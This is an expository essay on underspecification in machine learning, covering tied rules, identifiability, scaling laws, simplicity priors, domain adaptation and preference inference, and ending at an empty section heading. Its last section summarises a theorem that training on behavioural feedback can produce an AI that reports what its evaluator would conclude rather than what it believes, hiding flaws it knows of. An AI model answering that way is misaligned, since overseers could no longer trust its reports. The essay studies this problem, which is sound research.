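# Whether scale can remove underspecification in machine learning, or task-specific knowledge must be supplied

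## The question and the terms it depends on

In machine learning, a program finds a rule from examples instead of having a person write it. To make software that tells birds from cars, a developer collects photographs, labels each one "bird" or "car", and runs a training procedure that adjusts the numbers inside a model until its answers match the labels. Birds are mostly photographed in woods and fields, and cars on streets. If every picture in the collection follows that pattern, a model can get all the labels right by responding to either the shape of the object or the scenery. But given a photograph of a pigeon on a pavement, a model that responds to shape would answer "bird", and one that responds to scenery would answer "car".

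Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, used this example to show that a set of labelled pictures can lack information the task requires, in this case that the labels refer to objects and not to backgrounds. People find this too obvious to mention, but it isn't true of images in general. They note that colour or texture should matter more than shape when the task is to recognise traffic signs or segment medical images. Some researchers expect such information to emerge on its own as datasets and models grow, while others think a person has to supply it for each task.

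### Training, testing and ties between models

The usual workflow starts with a random split of the labelled examples. The developer picks a family of candidate models, typically a neural network with a fixed layout and a great many adjustable numbers (its parameters), and a training algorithm searches that family for settings that make few errors on one part of the split. The model never trains on the other, held-out part, which the developer uses to check the result and to choose between variants. If examples (X, Y) come from a distribution P, and ℓ is the penalty for a wrong answer, the developer wants a model f with a low risk:

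$$R_P(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim P}\,[\ell(f(X),Y)]$$

This is the average penalty over everything that P might produce, and the held-out score estimates it. The estimate is good for further data from P, which researchers call in-distribution. Data from a different source, such as another country or make of camera, are out-of-distribution, and the held-out score is no guarantee of performance on them.

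*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) uses this gap to define underspecification. The near-optimal set is all the models that a training procedure could return with about the same risk on P. The procedure is underspecified if that set has many members. This does harm when the members behave differently on data from other distributions. The set may well include the model everybody wants, but ranking models only by their risk on P gives no reason to choose it over the others.

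Teney and colleagues tried to quantify underspecification. They defined it as the share of the model family taken up by the largest group of models that all fit the training and validation data but almost always contradict each other out of distribution. Taken literally, the definition fails for yes-or-no labels, because among any three models at least two must agree on each input, so no group larger than two can qualify. In practice, they measured underspecification by how many clearly different models they could train to fit the same data. They treated it as a matter of degree and expected some in all but the simplest tasks.

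Training returns one model even when many would fit the data equally well. Inductive bias is whatever makes a learning procedure select that model over the others. Every procedure needs it, even in-distribution, because infinitely many curves pass through any ten points on a graph. Some of it comes from deliberate decisions, such as the layout of the network. Much of it comes from choices that engineers make for convenience, like the batch size or the random starting values, and D'Amour and colleagues found that changing only the random seed could alter how a model behaved in new conditions. They exposed the differences with stress tests, which evaluate a model on inputs chosen to reveal which rule it has learned. A stress test may compare accuracy across subgroups of patients, use images from an unfamiliar camera, or alter one detail of an input and check whether the output changes when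 it shouldn't.

### Failures that resemble underspecification

A model can perform poorly in use for reasons unrelated to ties. The simplest is too little training data. A model trained on forty photographs may learn accidental features of those forty and then do badly on new photographs from the same source. Held-out testing detects this problem, and training on more photographs of the same kind fixes it.

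In a structural conflict, by contrast, the rule people want scores worse on the training distribution than some other rule. D'Amour and colleagues cite a classifier of skin lesions that relied heavily on surgical ink. Doctors had drawn the ink around lesions they judged cancerous, perhaps using information that the photograph does not show, so the most accurate model on such images has to use it. But when the classifier is used to help make the diagnosis, the lesions will not yet be marked. The ink is a spurious feature, meaning that it predicts the label in the training data but not in the conditions where the model is meant to work. More images from the same clinics would only add evidence that ink predicts the label.

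When a problem is underspecified, the wanted rule and its rivals perform equally well on the training distribution. D'Amour and colleagues suggest distinguishing this from a structural conflict by training the same model twice. A conflict should produce the same defect both times, whereas an underspecified procedure may return models that fail in different ways. Resolving a conflict by steering a model away from the ink lowers its accuracy on the training distribution, but choosing the better of two tied rules need not.

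Real ties are seldom exact, which complicates the question of scale. Suppose one bird photograph in ten thousand shows a street. A collection of five thousand bird photographs will probably contain none of these, which makes the tie exact. A collection of fifty million will contain about five thousand, and the scenery rule gets them wrong. The rule is still right 99.99 percent of the time, so whether training replaces it depends on the inductive bias. Ties can also come from size alone. When a model has more parameters than there are examples, many settings fit perfectly, and D'Amour and colleagues count this as underspecification too. Adding examples reduces this ambiguity, but making the model bigger increases it.

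Other ties survive any amount of data from the same source. Identifiability is the property that unlimited data from a given source would single out one answer, and D'Amour and colleagues illustrate its absence with a textbook model of an epidemic. Let β be the rate at which infected people pass on the disease, and D the number of days for which they stay infectious. In the early weeks nearly everyone is still susceptible, and the number of infected people I follows

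$$\frac{dI}{dt} \approx \left(\beta - \frac{1}{D}\right) I$$

Case counts from those weeks therefore determine only the difference β − 1/D. A disease with β = 0.5 and D = 4 and one with β = 0.35 and D = 10 both grow at a rate of 0.25 a day. In this model, the first peaks with about 15 percent of the population infected at once and the second with about 36 percent. Even perfect counts from a thousand outbreaks would not distinguish the two diseases if every count stopped early. They could be distinguished by counts that continued past the peak or by clinical studies of how long patients stay infectious. Epidemiologists do use outside evidence such as these studies.

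### The claim of 2022

Teney and colleagues wrote that the prevalence of underspecification "suggests" that "task-specific knowledge and assumptions are often necessary" for building robust models, because such knowledge and assumptions "cannot emerge from simply scaling up data and architectures". Task-specific knowledge means information about what is wanted in a particular task that the training examples do not contain. Scaling means increasing the size of the model, the amount of data or the computation without changing the method. Teney and colleagues hedge their claim that such knowledge is needed, with "suggests" and "often", but they do not hedge the reason they give, that scaling cannot produce it.

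The claim rests on what they call the underspecification gap, the difference between the information in a dataset and the information needed to perform "as desired" on the task. One user may want fairness or interpretability, while another wants accuracy on unfamiliar images. Training that rewards only average accuracy on P does not constrain any of these. D'Amour and colleagues had similarly concluded that somebody has to add criteria for choosing within the near-optimal set, and that these criteria have to be specific to the application because they express what it requires. D'Amour and Heller (2021), in *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning*, were more guarded, and said that a good solution often takes domain expertise "when the available data fall short".

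Teney and colleagues analyse examples drawn independently from one distribution, but they accept that data alone can lead to good out-of-distribution behaviour if the data are heterogeneous. For instance, the data might come from several environments (data sources for the same task, such as individual hospitals) or include counterfactual examples, in which someone has changed the one detail that ought to change the label. The phrase "scaling up data" in their claim is therefore safest to read as adding more data from the same distribution, though they do not state this restriction there.

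### The Bitter Lesson

The best-known statement of the opposing view, *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), predates the claim. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (the study of programs that learn by trial, error and reward), looked back over seventy years of artificial intelligence and concluded that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". He described a pattern that repeats across fields. Researchers build their own understanding into a system, which helps until progress levels off, and then a cruder method that can use more computation overtakes it. In 1997 a computer using massive search beat the chess champion Kasparov, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode an understanding of chess. The same happened in Go about twenty years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods outperformed systems built on knowledge of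 phonemes and the vocal tract, and in vision, learned features replaced hand-designed edge detectors.

Even in his vision example, some human knowledge remains, since he grants that the winning networks still use certain invariances and convolution, which applies the same small filter at every position in an image. The task also matters. In chess and Go, the rules determine the winner automatically and unambiguously, so a program can play itself millions of times without any doubt about which goal its makers intended. Rogers (2026), in slides on what she calls the human knowledge loophole in the lesson, argues that language lacks this advantage. People have to keep supplying facts and linguistic patterns, and a system that largely models human knowledge cannot avoid depending on it.

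Sutton has since said something similar about large language models. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Richard Sutton* (2025), he called it "an interesting question" whether they are a case of the bitter lesson at all. He described them as using massive computation but also as a way of putting in a great deal of human knowledge, and he expects systems that learn from their own experience to supersede them. He also came close to the diagnosis of Teney and colleagues. He said that when a problem has several solutions, some of which generalise well and others badly, "there's nothing in the algorithms that will cause them to generalize well". When models do generalise, he said, it is because researchers tinkered until they found a version that did. He described the bitter lesson as an observation about a particular seventy years, which need not hold for the next seventy.

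None of this has persuaded Sutton to favour building knowledge in. The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026) reports that he told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in May 2026 that he wanted to design an agent whose mind "contains nothing specific to the world". Hu (2026), in *Turing laureate Richard Sutton: AI must evolve on its own like an infant*, reports that at a Shanghai conference in July he counted even three-dimensional space and the laws of physics as contents of one particular world, which an agent should discover for itself. He has no large-scale demonstration yet, and he told the MIT audience that reliable methods for continual learning do not exist. His proposal also leaves room for task-specific knowledge in the reward, which an agent needs in order to learn from experience. Sutton told Patel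 that the reward function is "arbitrary" and could be winning, if the task is chess, or perhaps getting nuts, for a squirrel. If a machine is to do a job for someone, that person still has to specify what counts as success.

### What scaling laws measure

Confidence in scale rests largely on neural scaling laws, which are empirical patterns in how a model's loss falls as it is scaled up. The loss L usually measures how little probability the model gave to the right answer, and it falls as a power of the number of parameters N, the amount of training data or the computation used. The simplest form is L ≈ aN^(−α). If α were 0.1, ten times as many parameters would cut the loss by about a fifth, and another tenfold increase would cut the remaining loss by a fifth again. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) describes the pattern as remarkably consistent but warns against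 treating it as a law of physics, because the exponents are not necessarily universal and the shape of the curve may be an artefact of how researchers fit it.

Performance on particular tasks changes less smoothly with scale than the loss does. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined existing data and found that task performance closely followed a linear trend in only 39 percent of cases. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that some tasks improve steadily with scale while others level off or get worse. These irregular curves are still partly predictable. A network trained on earlier accuracy curves forecast performance on 66 tasks with an average error of 1.99 percent, compared with 3.56 percent for a standard formula.

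A curve of in-distribution loss cannot show which member of a near-optimal set training returned, because all members have about the same loss by definition. Accuracy on data from a different distribution is more informative, but it often rises because the model is better overall. Researchers therefore also look at effective robustness, which is the accuracy on such data beyond what the model's ordinary test accuracy would predict.

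### Which data, and whose knowledge

"More data" can mean further examples from the same source, or broader data from new sources in which rival rules make different predictions. *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (2026) tests image generators on count, size, position and rotation outside the range of their training images. Going from 10,000 to 80,000 images of the same kind improved none of these skills by more than the variation between random seeds. Enlarging the model from 22 million to about 306 million parameters on the same data raised accuracy outside the range by 19.6 percentage points for count and 12.8 for position, with a wide spread between runs, but lowered it by 7.0 for size and 6.0 for rotation. Accuracy within the training range was already perfect, so testing only within that range would have missed these differences. An eightfold increase in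 data is small by current standards, and each setting had only three runs.

More training data of the same kind can help. In *A Very Big Video Reasoning Suite* (2026), raising the number of training samples to 500,000 improved a video model on both familiar and unfamiliar kinds of task. But the gains tailed off, and a 15 percent gap remained between performance on familiar and unfamiliar tasks. The researchers concluded that more data from a fixed set of tasks would not be enough, and they plan to add new families of tasks.

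Varied training examples can lead a network to learn the general rule even when they leave cases out. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) studies transformers, the type of network used in language models, on the simple task of predicting a linear function's next output from a few example inputs and outputs. Each function corresponds to a direction in space, and the training functions came only from a cap of the sphere of possible directions. With a narrow cap, the network learned a solution specialised to those directions. Once the cap passed a certain width, still short of the whole sphere, the network instead learned a general solution that also worked for directions absent from training. These results are for linear functions, which are very different from photographs.

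Task-specific knowledge can enter in many ways. A designer can build it into the architecture, for example through equivariance, which means that transforming the input transforms the output in the corresponding way, so that rotating a molecule rotates the predicted forces on its atoms. It can also go into the loss, as a penalty for relying on the background, or into augmentation, the practice of training on altered copies of the examples. Teney and colleagues remark that rotated copies may help with flowers but not with traffic signs. Some methods train on pairs of images that should count as alike, and whoever chooses the pairs decides what the model may ignore. A developer can leave training unchanged and use a small out-of-distribution validation set to choose among the finished models, or ask an expert to inspect what each one relies on. People can mark the part of an image that justifies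 its label. A system that reads instructions can be given the instruction "label the object, whatever is behind it".

Several of these routes are also ways of choosing data, so the two sides can mean different things by "scaling". If it means adding photographs from the original collection, and both rules fit that collection equally well, the 2022 claim is true almost as a matter of logic. If it means photographing birds in streets, the new data will settle the choice, but whoever collected it already knew which rule was wrong. The dispute is open in the case between these, where a developer gathers an enormous amount of varied material with no particular task in mind and it happens to include examples that distinguish the rules. How often that happens is an empirical question. Even then, the labels have to come from somewhere, since a photograph of a gull over a car park is correctly labelled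 "bird" for one user and "city" for another.

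## Proofs that unlimited data can leave rival rules standing

A large, varied collection may happen to contain photographs in which shape and scenery point to different labels. A short calculation shows how much each such photograph helps a learner, and what happens if there are none.

### The value of one conflicting photograph

Suppose a labeller names the object in each photograph and makes a slip one time in a hundred. A learner considers two explanations of the labels, that they follow shape or that they follow scenery. Bayes' rule gives the odds between them once the data are in:

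$$\frac{P(\text{shape}\mid \text{data})}{P(\text{scenery}\mid \text{data})} = \frac{P(\text{shape})}{P(\text{scenery})}\times\frac{P(\text{data}\mid \text{shape})}{P(\text{data}\mid \text{scenery})}$$

If every bird is in a wood and every car is on a street, both explanations give each label the same probability. The last fraction is then exactly 1 however many photographs the learner sees, so its odds don't change. D'Amour and colleagues liken this to a lack of positivity, the term in causal inference for data in which some combination of conditions never occurs.

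Now suppose shape and scenery conflict in a fraction e of the photographs. For a pigeon on a pavement, the label "bird" has probability 0.99 if labels follow shape and 0.01 if they follow scenery, so seeing that label multiplies the odds in favour of shape by 99. A learner that starts out a million to one against shape reaches roughly even odds after three such photographs, and a fourth makes shape about 96 times as likely as scenery. If e is one in ten thousand, a collection of 40,000 photographs will contain about four. The result depends on the number of photographs, n, multiplied by e, so scale helps as long as e is not zero.

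Photographs in which shape and scenery conflict are too rare to affect accuracy much. In a held-out set of 10,000 photographs, a model that follows shape and one that follows scenery would disagree on about one, and more than a third of such sets would contain no conflict. Choosing the model with the better held-out score is therefore close to choosing at random.

Whether training uses the conflicts depends on how it weighs them. Bayes' rule multiplies the evidence from every photograph, so the total evidence keeps growing while the starting odds stay fixed. Many training recipes instead minimise the average loss plus a penalty of fixed strength, for example on large parameter values. If both models put 99 percent of the probability on their answers, a conflict rate of one in ten thousand adds about 0.00045 to the scenery model's average loss, however large the collection. If the scenery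 model's penalty is lower by more than that, its total is lower at 40,000 photographs and at 40 billion. A large network can also follow scenery and memorise the exceptions, so that it fits every training photograph but still misclassifies a new photograph of a pigeon on a pavement.

Enlarging the network adds no photographs, so it provides no evidence to break an exact tie. It can change the starting odds, however, and Bayes' rule allows a larger network to start with odds that favour shape. The 2022 claim by Teney and colleagues covers "data and architectures" together. For an exact tie, the calculation proves the part about data, but the part about architectures needs a separate argument because a larger model's starting odds might happen to favour the intended rule.

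D'Amour and colleagues analysed a case in which data and model grow together. Their network has a first layer of random, fixed weights and a trained second layer. They let the numbers of examples, neurons and input dimensions go to infinity in fixed proportion. Two networks with independently drawn first layers then have indistinguishable in-distribution error but make very different predictions. For either network, some small shift of the inputs roughly triples its error but hardly affects the other's. This result is weaker than it may seem, because the shift is adversarial, chosen with knowledge of the network's random weights, and because the inputs gain dimensions as fast as examples arrive, so the learner never has unlimited data about a fixed problem.

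### An epidemic observed only in its early weeks

Early case counts in the epidemic model fix only β − 1/D, the transmission rate minus the inverse of the days infectious. The height of the peak depends on a different combination, R = βD, which is the number of people whom one case infects at the start. Let s be the share of the population still susceptible and i the share infected at a given moment. Dividing the model's equation for infections by its equation for susceptibles gives

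$$\frac{di}{ds} = -1 + \frac{1}{Rs}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad i = 1 - s + \frac{\ln s}{R}$$

for an outbreak that begins with almost everyone susceptible. Infections peak when s = 1/R, at a share of

$$i_{\max} = 1 - \frac{1 + \ln R}{R}$$

If early counts grow at 0.2 a day, then R = 1 + 0.2D, and D can be any positive number. All the diseases in this table produce the same early curve.

| Days infectious (D) | Transmission rate (β) | R | Share infected at the peak |
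|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.5% |
| 5 | 0.4 | 2 | 15% |
| 10 | 0.3 | 3 | 30% |
| 20 | 0.25 | 5 | 48% |

When D'Amour and colleagues fitted this model to early counts by gradient descent, the forecast depended on the starting value of D. Drawing the starting values from a different distribution changed the distribution of forecasts, so the spread of forecasts across many runs partly reflects the programmer's choice of starting values.

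The tie is exact only if nobody leaves the susceptible group. In the full model, the growth rate is βs − 1/D, which falls as people catch the disease. By the time 0.5 percent of the population is infected at once, growth has slowed to about 0.196 a day for the disease with D = 5 and 0.198 for the one with D = 10. Over a week, that difference changes the case count by about 1 percent. Perfect counts would reveal it, but any realistic reporting error would hide it, so a fitting procedure can easily miss it, as with the rare street pigeons.

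### Why every learner needs a bias

These examples have only a few rival rules. If a learner allows every possible rule, the labels it has seen never determine the label of an unseen input. Suppose inputs have three yes-or-no features, which makes eight possible inputs, and the learner has seen labels for five. Eight rules fit those labels, and for each of the three unseen inputs, four of the rules give yes and four give no. A sixth label halves the number of rules, but the remaining four are still evenly split on each of the other two inputs. Photographs have so many possible pixel patterns that a collection of any size leaves almost all of them unseen.

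In 1980, Tom Mitchell defined bias as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from strict consistency with the examples (quoted in Gordon and desJardins). A learner without such a bias can recall the examples it has seen but has no grounds for any other prediction.

David Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorem of 1996 concerns a learner's average accuracy over all possible labellings of the inputs, with each labelling weighted equally. In a task with two possible labels, every learner averages 50 percent on inputs it has not seen, because for each labelling that makes a guess right, there is another that differs only on that input and makes the guess wrong. People often cite the theorem as proof that each task needs its own specially designed learner.

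Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, reject that use of the no-free-lunch theorem because real tasks do not resemble a uniform draw from all labellings. They measure the difference by Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a given object in a chosen programming language. Almost all labellings are patternless, so no program much shorter than the full list of labels can produce them. Fewer than one in a million can be shortened by 21 bits or more. Goldblum and colleagues showed that trained networks compress the labels of real datasets by far more than that. They also proved their own no-free-lunch theorem, in which learning fails because random labels cannot be compressed.

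If real tasks tend to have short descriptions, one learner that favours short descriptions can do well on many of them. Goldblum and colleagues turned tables of data on subjects such as advertising clicks and airline delays into images and gave them to convolutional networks designed for photographs. The networks predicted well, although neighbouring pixels had no spatial relation. In another experiment, they blended a small vision network with a large one and penalised departures from the small one. The blend did well on both small and large datasets. They also calculated that if a developer used 20,000 validation examples to choose among 100 million models, the chosen model's validation score would, with 99 percent confidence, be within 3.4 percentage points of its true accuracy.

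This is a good answer to the claim that no general-purpose learner can succeed, and the spread of one architecture, the transformer, across text, images and tables supports it. But all of these results concern accuracy on further data from the same source, so they don't help choose between a model that follows shape and one that follows scenery. If the 100 million candidates include both, the two will score the same on the validation examples. Goldblum and colleagues also distinguish tasks on which a learner generalises poorly from failures on out-of-distribution inputs.

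### What a preference for simple rules selects

A preference for simplicity breaks ties between rules that fit the data equally well. Suppose a learner gives each rule a starting probability proportional to 2^(−K), where K is the rule's length in bits. Each bit of difference in length between two tied rules then doubles the odds in favour of the shorter one. If "mostly green means bird" is 40 bits shorter than a description of a bird's outline, the learner favours the scenery rule by about a trillion to one, which is the wrong choice for anyone who wants objects recognised.

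The lengths depend on the programming language. A language with a built-in command for average colour makes the scenery rule short, and one with a built-in command for outlines does the same for the shape rule. Theorists usually treat this as harmless, because an object's lengths in two general-purpose languages differ by at most a constant, the length of a program that translates one language into the other. Enough evidence outweighs any constant, but in an exact tie no evidence favours either rule, so the constant can decide the outcome permanently. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, point out that the constant can be arbitrarily large and that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable. A person could always choose a language that makes the wanted rule the shortest, but that choice would supply task-specific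 knowledge.

Conflicting photographs change this quickly. If labels are 99 percent reliable, each such photograph provides about 6.6 bits of evidence, so seven outweigh a 40-bit lead. The scenery rule can fit them only by adding a list of exceptions that grows with the collection, while the shape rule stays the same length. On sufficiently varied data, the wanted rule may therefore also be the simplest one that fits. This is probably the best theoretical reason to expect scale to help, but it assumes that the learner weighs total length against total evidence. Experiments must determine how far trained networks do this.

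Exact ties pose a further difficulty that no choice of language can remove. Two people could have the same tied photographs with the same labels, 1 and 0, but one uses 1 to mean a bird and the other uses it to mean woodland. Their datasets are identical, so a procedure that receives only the dataset must treat both people the same way, however large it is and whichever rules it is built to favour. Its answer for a pigeon on a pavement will be wrong for one of them. The argument no longer applies if the procedure receives more than the dataset, such as a sentence stating what 1 means.

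### One set of observations, several hidden causes

Unlimited observational data can also fail to show which of two variables causes the other. Suppose half of a population takes a supplement, half feels well, and 80 percent either do both or do neither. The supplement may make people feel well, or feeling well may make people more likely to take it. Both explanations can produce the same table of frequencies, so surveying more people only makes the estimates of those frequencies more precise. Yet if a government gave everyone the supplement, 80 percent would feel well under the first explanation and 50 percent under the second. Researchers who draw causes as arrows in a graph would call the graphs for these two explanations observationally equivalent. An experiment would settle which explanation is right, and so might a true assumption about the form of the relationship.

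The same difficulty arises when a program tries to find the factors behind a set of images without any labels. Researchers call a representation disentangled if each of its numbers tracks one factor, such as an object's size or its brightness. Locatello and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that no method can guarantee this for arbitrary data. A simple case shows why. Let z₁ and z₂ be independent factors, each with a standard normal distribution (the bell curve), and define

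$$u_1 = \frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad u_2 = \frac{z_1 - z_2}{\sqrt{2}}$$

The mixtures u₁ and u₂ are independent and normally distributed, like z₁ and z₂. We can therefore describe the same collection of images as made from either pair, but a representation that separates one pair must mix the other. Locatello and colleagues show that infinitely many such descriptions exist whenever there are at least two independent factors.

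Their later *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) stresses that this holds even with infinite data, whereas with labels, even copying the label of the nearest examples approaches the best possible accuracy as data grow. The theorem covers only statistically independent factors, and *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) expects, but does not prove, that it extends to dependent ones. The theorem also allows every conceivable way of generating images. Real images may have structure that rules out most of the alternatives, and some models may naturally settle on the factors that people would name. The proof shows that such success would come from a match between the model's bias and the world, and that the images alone could not guarantee it.

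### Labels from one source and predictions for another

Developers often have plentiful labelled data from one source and only unlabelled data from the place where they want to use the model. The theory of domain adaptation studies when this is enough. One of its standard results, associated with Ben-David, Crammer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, bounds the error on the target. In a form close to the one that Tian (2024), in *Lecture 2*, gives, it states that with high probability

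$$R_T(\hat h) \le \min_{h\in H} R_S(h) + 2C\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{VC}(H)}{n}} + \mathbb{E}_S|f_S(X)-f_T(X)| + d_{TV}(P_S,P_T)$$

Here S is the source, T the target, and ĥ the model that does best on n labelled source examples. C is a constant, and VC(H) measures how flexible the family of models H is. The labelling rules are f_S in the source and f_T in the target. The last term is the total variation distance between the source and target input distributions, which is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they do not overlap.

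More source data shrinks only the term that contains n. A more flexible family can lower the first term but needs more data to keep the second small. The last two terms describe how the source and target differ, and neither more source data nor a larger model changes them. If the source has birds in woods and cars on streets, and the target has birds on streets and cars in woods, the distance is 1 and the bound gives no guarantee. A model may still succeed, because the bound is only an upper limit.

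Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, proved that failure can be unavoidable for a learner without labelled target data. They considered three assumptions: that the training and target inputs have similar distributions, that some model in the family has low error on both, and that any given input would have the same label in both. If either of the first two assumptions is missing, the learner has no guarantee of low target error, even when the other two hold.

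The bird photographs illustrate the first of these cases. The learner has unlimited labelled photographs from the source and unlimited unlabelled ones from the target. In one world the labels follow shape everywhere, and in another they follow scenery everywhere. In each world, a given photograph has the same label in the source and the target, and some model makes no errors in either. The learner sees identical data in both worlds, but every target photograph's label is reversed between them, so the learner's error rate on the target must average 50 percent across the two.

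A popular remedy is to learn features that have the same distribution in the source and target data, then train a classifier on them. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues constructed a counterexample in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, where the features match and the source error is small but the model still fails on the target. The same can happen with the reversed photographs. Suppose half the photographs in each dataset show woods and half show streets, and a network keeps only the scenery. Its features then have the same distribution in both datasets and its source error is zero, but it gets every target photograph wrong.

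Collecting more unlabelled target data can still help when stronger assumptions hold. Ben-David and Urner, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, found that even under very strong assumptions about how the training and target data are related, the number of examples a learner needs can grow without limit as the set of possible inputs grows. In some settings, however, most of those examples can be unlabelled target data, which are often much cheaper to collect than labelled data.

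### Language models with the same loss

A language model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, from the text so far. Its loss is an average over the text that its source produces, so a passage the source never produces does not affect the loss. Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) use this in *Position* to show that models with the lowest possible loss can still differ. Their source generates strings of a's followed by the same number of b's, such as aabb. Every string obeys two rules, that the counts match and that no a comes after a b. A prompt such as abaa already breaks the rule about order. A model may or may not finish it so that the counts match, and the loss is the same either way.

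They trained a small transformer on these strings and gave it prompts that broke the rule about order. Averaged over 20 random seeds, it made the counts match in 43.7 percent of cases, with individual runs between 33.9 and 62.9 percent. They then trained two more versions with additional examples of rule-breaking prompts. When the added completions had unequal counts, the model never made the counts match, and when they had equal counts, it did so 83 percent of the time. The validation losses of the three versions were 0.0215, 0.0223 and 0.0199. Because these losses are close but not identical, the experiment shows only a near tie, and the exact tie rests on the mathematical proof. A few examples of a new kind can also determine which rule the model follows when more strings from the original source would not.

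Reizinger and colleagues accept that if every sequence has some chance of appearing, as may be nearly true of text on the internet, only one set of predictions reaches the minimum loss. But they prove that models very close to that minimum can still lack an important ability. Their example is in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. Earlier researchers had proved that a model that exactly matches a simplified source of text has this ability once the prompt contains enough examples. Reizinger and colleagues change such a model's answers only after prompts with exactly n examples, making the second most likely answer the most likely. The chance that the source produces such a prompt shrinks exponentially with n, so a large enough n makes the increase in loss arbitrarily small.

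As with the rare pigeon, training penalises the error only weakly, and here the penalty is even smaller. However, the construction is artificial. The altered model fails at one prompt length and may work at others, and nothing suggests that ordinary training would produce it. The penalty also depends on how rare the prompts are, and it would be much larger in a collection with many passages made up of worked examples.

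Fixing a language model's predictions can also fix some of its internal properties. In many models, the step from the vector for "easy" to the vector for "easiest" is parallel to the step from "lucky" to "luckiest". Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2025) proved in *All or None* that, under suitable conditions, either all models with the same predictions share a given linear pattern of this kind or none do, even if their internal vectors have different numbers of dimensions. Fitting the data can therefore determine some properties of a model while leaving others to its bias, and each property has to be proved separately. The theorem covers only models that agree on every sequence, so it does not settle how two models behave on prompts where their predictions can differ.

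### Inferring what people want

Some researchers hope that a machine could learn what people want by watching what they do. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by two hidden parts. A reward function R gives the value of each action in each situation. A planner p, which includes the person's biases and mistakes, turns a reward function into behaviour. An observer sees only the behaviour π = p(R). Someone who buys a lottery ticket every week may want money and misjudge her chances, or she may judge them correctly and enjoy the draw.

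Any reward function can fit a person's behaviour, because for every reward function there is some planner that would produce that behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so further observation cannot help. Asking her does not help either, because her answer is also behaviour, and the observer has to decide whether to believe it. If an assistant tries to serve her without assumptions about the planner, then whatever policy it follows, there is some reward function under which it loses at least half as much as the worst possible policy could.

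A preference for simplicity rescued learning from Wolpert's theorem, but here it makes the problem worse. Armstrong and Mindermann show that three useless explanations of a person's behaviour are among the shortest. In one, she values nothing and has a planner that always produces the observed behaviour. In another, she is perfectly rational and her reward is for exactly the actions she takes. In the third, she hates those actions and always chooses what she hates most. Each requires little more than a description of the behaviour, which every explanation must contain in some form. Another explanation reverses both the values in the sensible explanation and the way she pursues them. The two reversals cancel, so the behaviour is the same and the description is almost the same length.

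These results hold for programming languages in which simple operations such as reversing a sign have short programs. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the sensible explanation is longer than the useless ones, and support this with evidence that judgements of rationality are intricate and vary between cultures, individuals, and even with the order of survey questions. They conclude that an observer needs what they call normative assumptions, about which rewards are plausible or what counts as a mistake, and that observation alone cannot supply these.

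They do not think the problem is hopeless. People regularly judge what others want and often agree, so they must share such assumptions, and a few of them might be enough for data to settle the rest. Human writing contains countless judgements of this kind, and a model trained on a great deal of it could learn to predict them very well. Someone would still have to decide that those judgements, rather than one of the shorter explanations, should guide what the machine does.

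### Rewarding answers that are always correct

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) uses similar reasoning to prove a theorem about honesty. It considers how to train an AI system to report what it believes, including beliefs about facts that its developers cannot check. In one example, a system learns to judge whether computer code is correct, and a human engineer marks its answers. Even if every mark during training is right, the system could learn either to report whether the code works or to report what the engineer would conclude. Both goals lead to the same answers in training, but to different answers later, on code with a flaw too subtle for the engineer to find.

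Friedl and colleagues model the situation as a causal graph that includes the facts, the system's answer, the evaluator and the reward. They call an answer honest if it is the one the system considers most probable. An agent is robustly capable on a set of conditions if it acts optimally for its reward in all of them. The theorem assumes that the evaluator makes no mistakes under the training conditions but makes some under others. If the training method does not favour any of the agents that are robustly capable in training, it may produce one that imitates the evaluator instead of an honest one. The proof shows that the two goals lead to the same optimal behaviour throughout training but different optimal behaviour elsewhere.

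A companion theorem covers an evaluator who makes mistakes during training that the system can learn to predict. Every robustly capable agent then imitates the evaluator, because honest answers earn less reward. This is a structural conflict rather than underspecification, and more feedback of the same kind would only make the imitation more accurate. Correcting the evaluator's mistakes removes the conflict but leaves the rival rules tied.

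Greater capability helps with only part of this problem. Friedl and colleagues also prove that, in suitable environments, a sufficiently capable agent with enough information will have correct beliefs, so its honest answers will be true. Such an agent will know that the code is flawed, but it still might not tell the engineer.

According to the abstract of their paper, no strategy based on feedback that "depends only on agent behaviour" can produce an honest agent "with certainty". The theorem rules out certainty but gives no probability that training will go wrong. It also relies on indifference, which Friedl and colleagues define by what the developers know about the possible outcomes of training. A real training method has an inductive bias, which might favour honest agents even if the feedback does not. The theorem would not apply to developers who could prove this about their method.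 Developers might also use feedback that does not depend only on behaviour, and Friedl and colleagues suggest interpretability methods, which examine a model's internal workings, as one source. If people or tools could evaluate the subtle code correctly and add it to the training conditions, the two goals would no longer tie on those cases. The theorem would then apply only to cases the improved evaluator still gets wrong.

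## What added data or assumptions are proved to settle the choice

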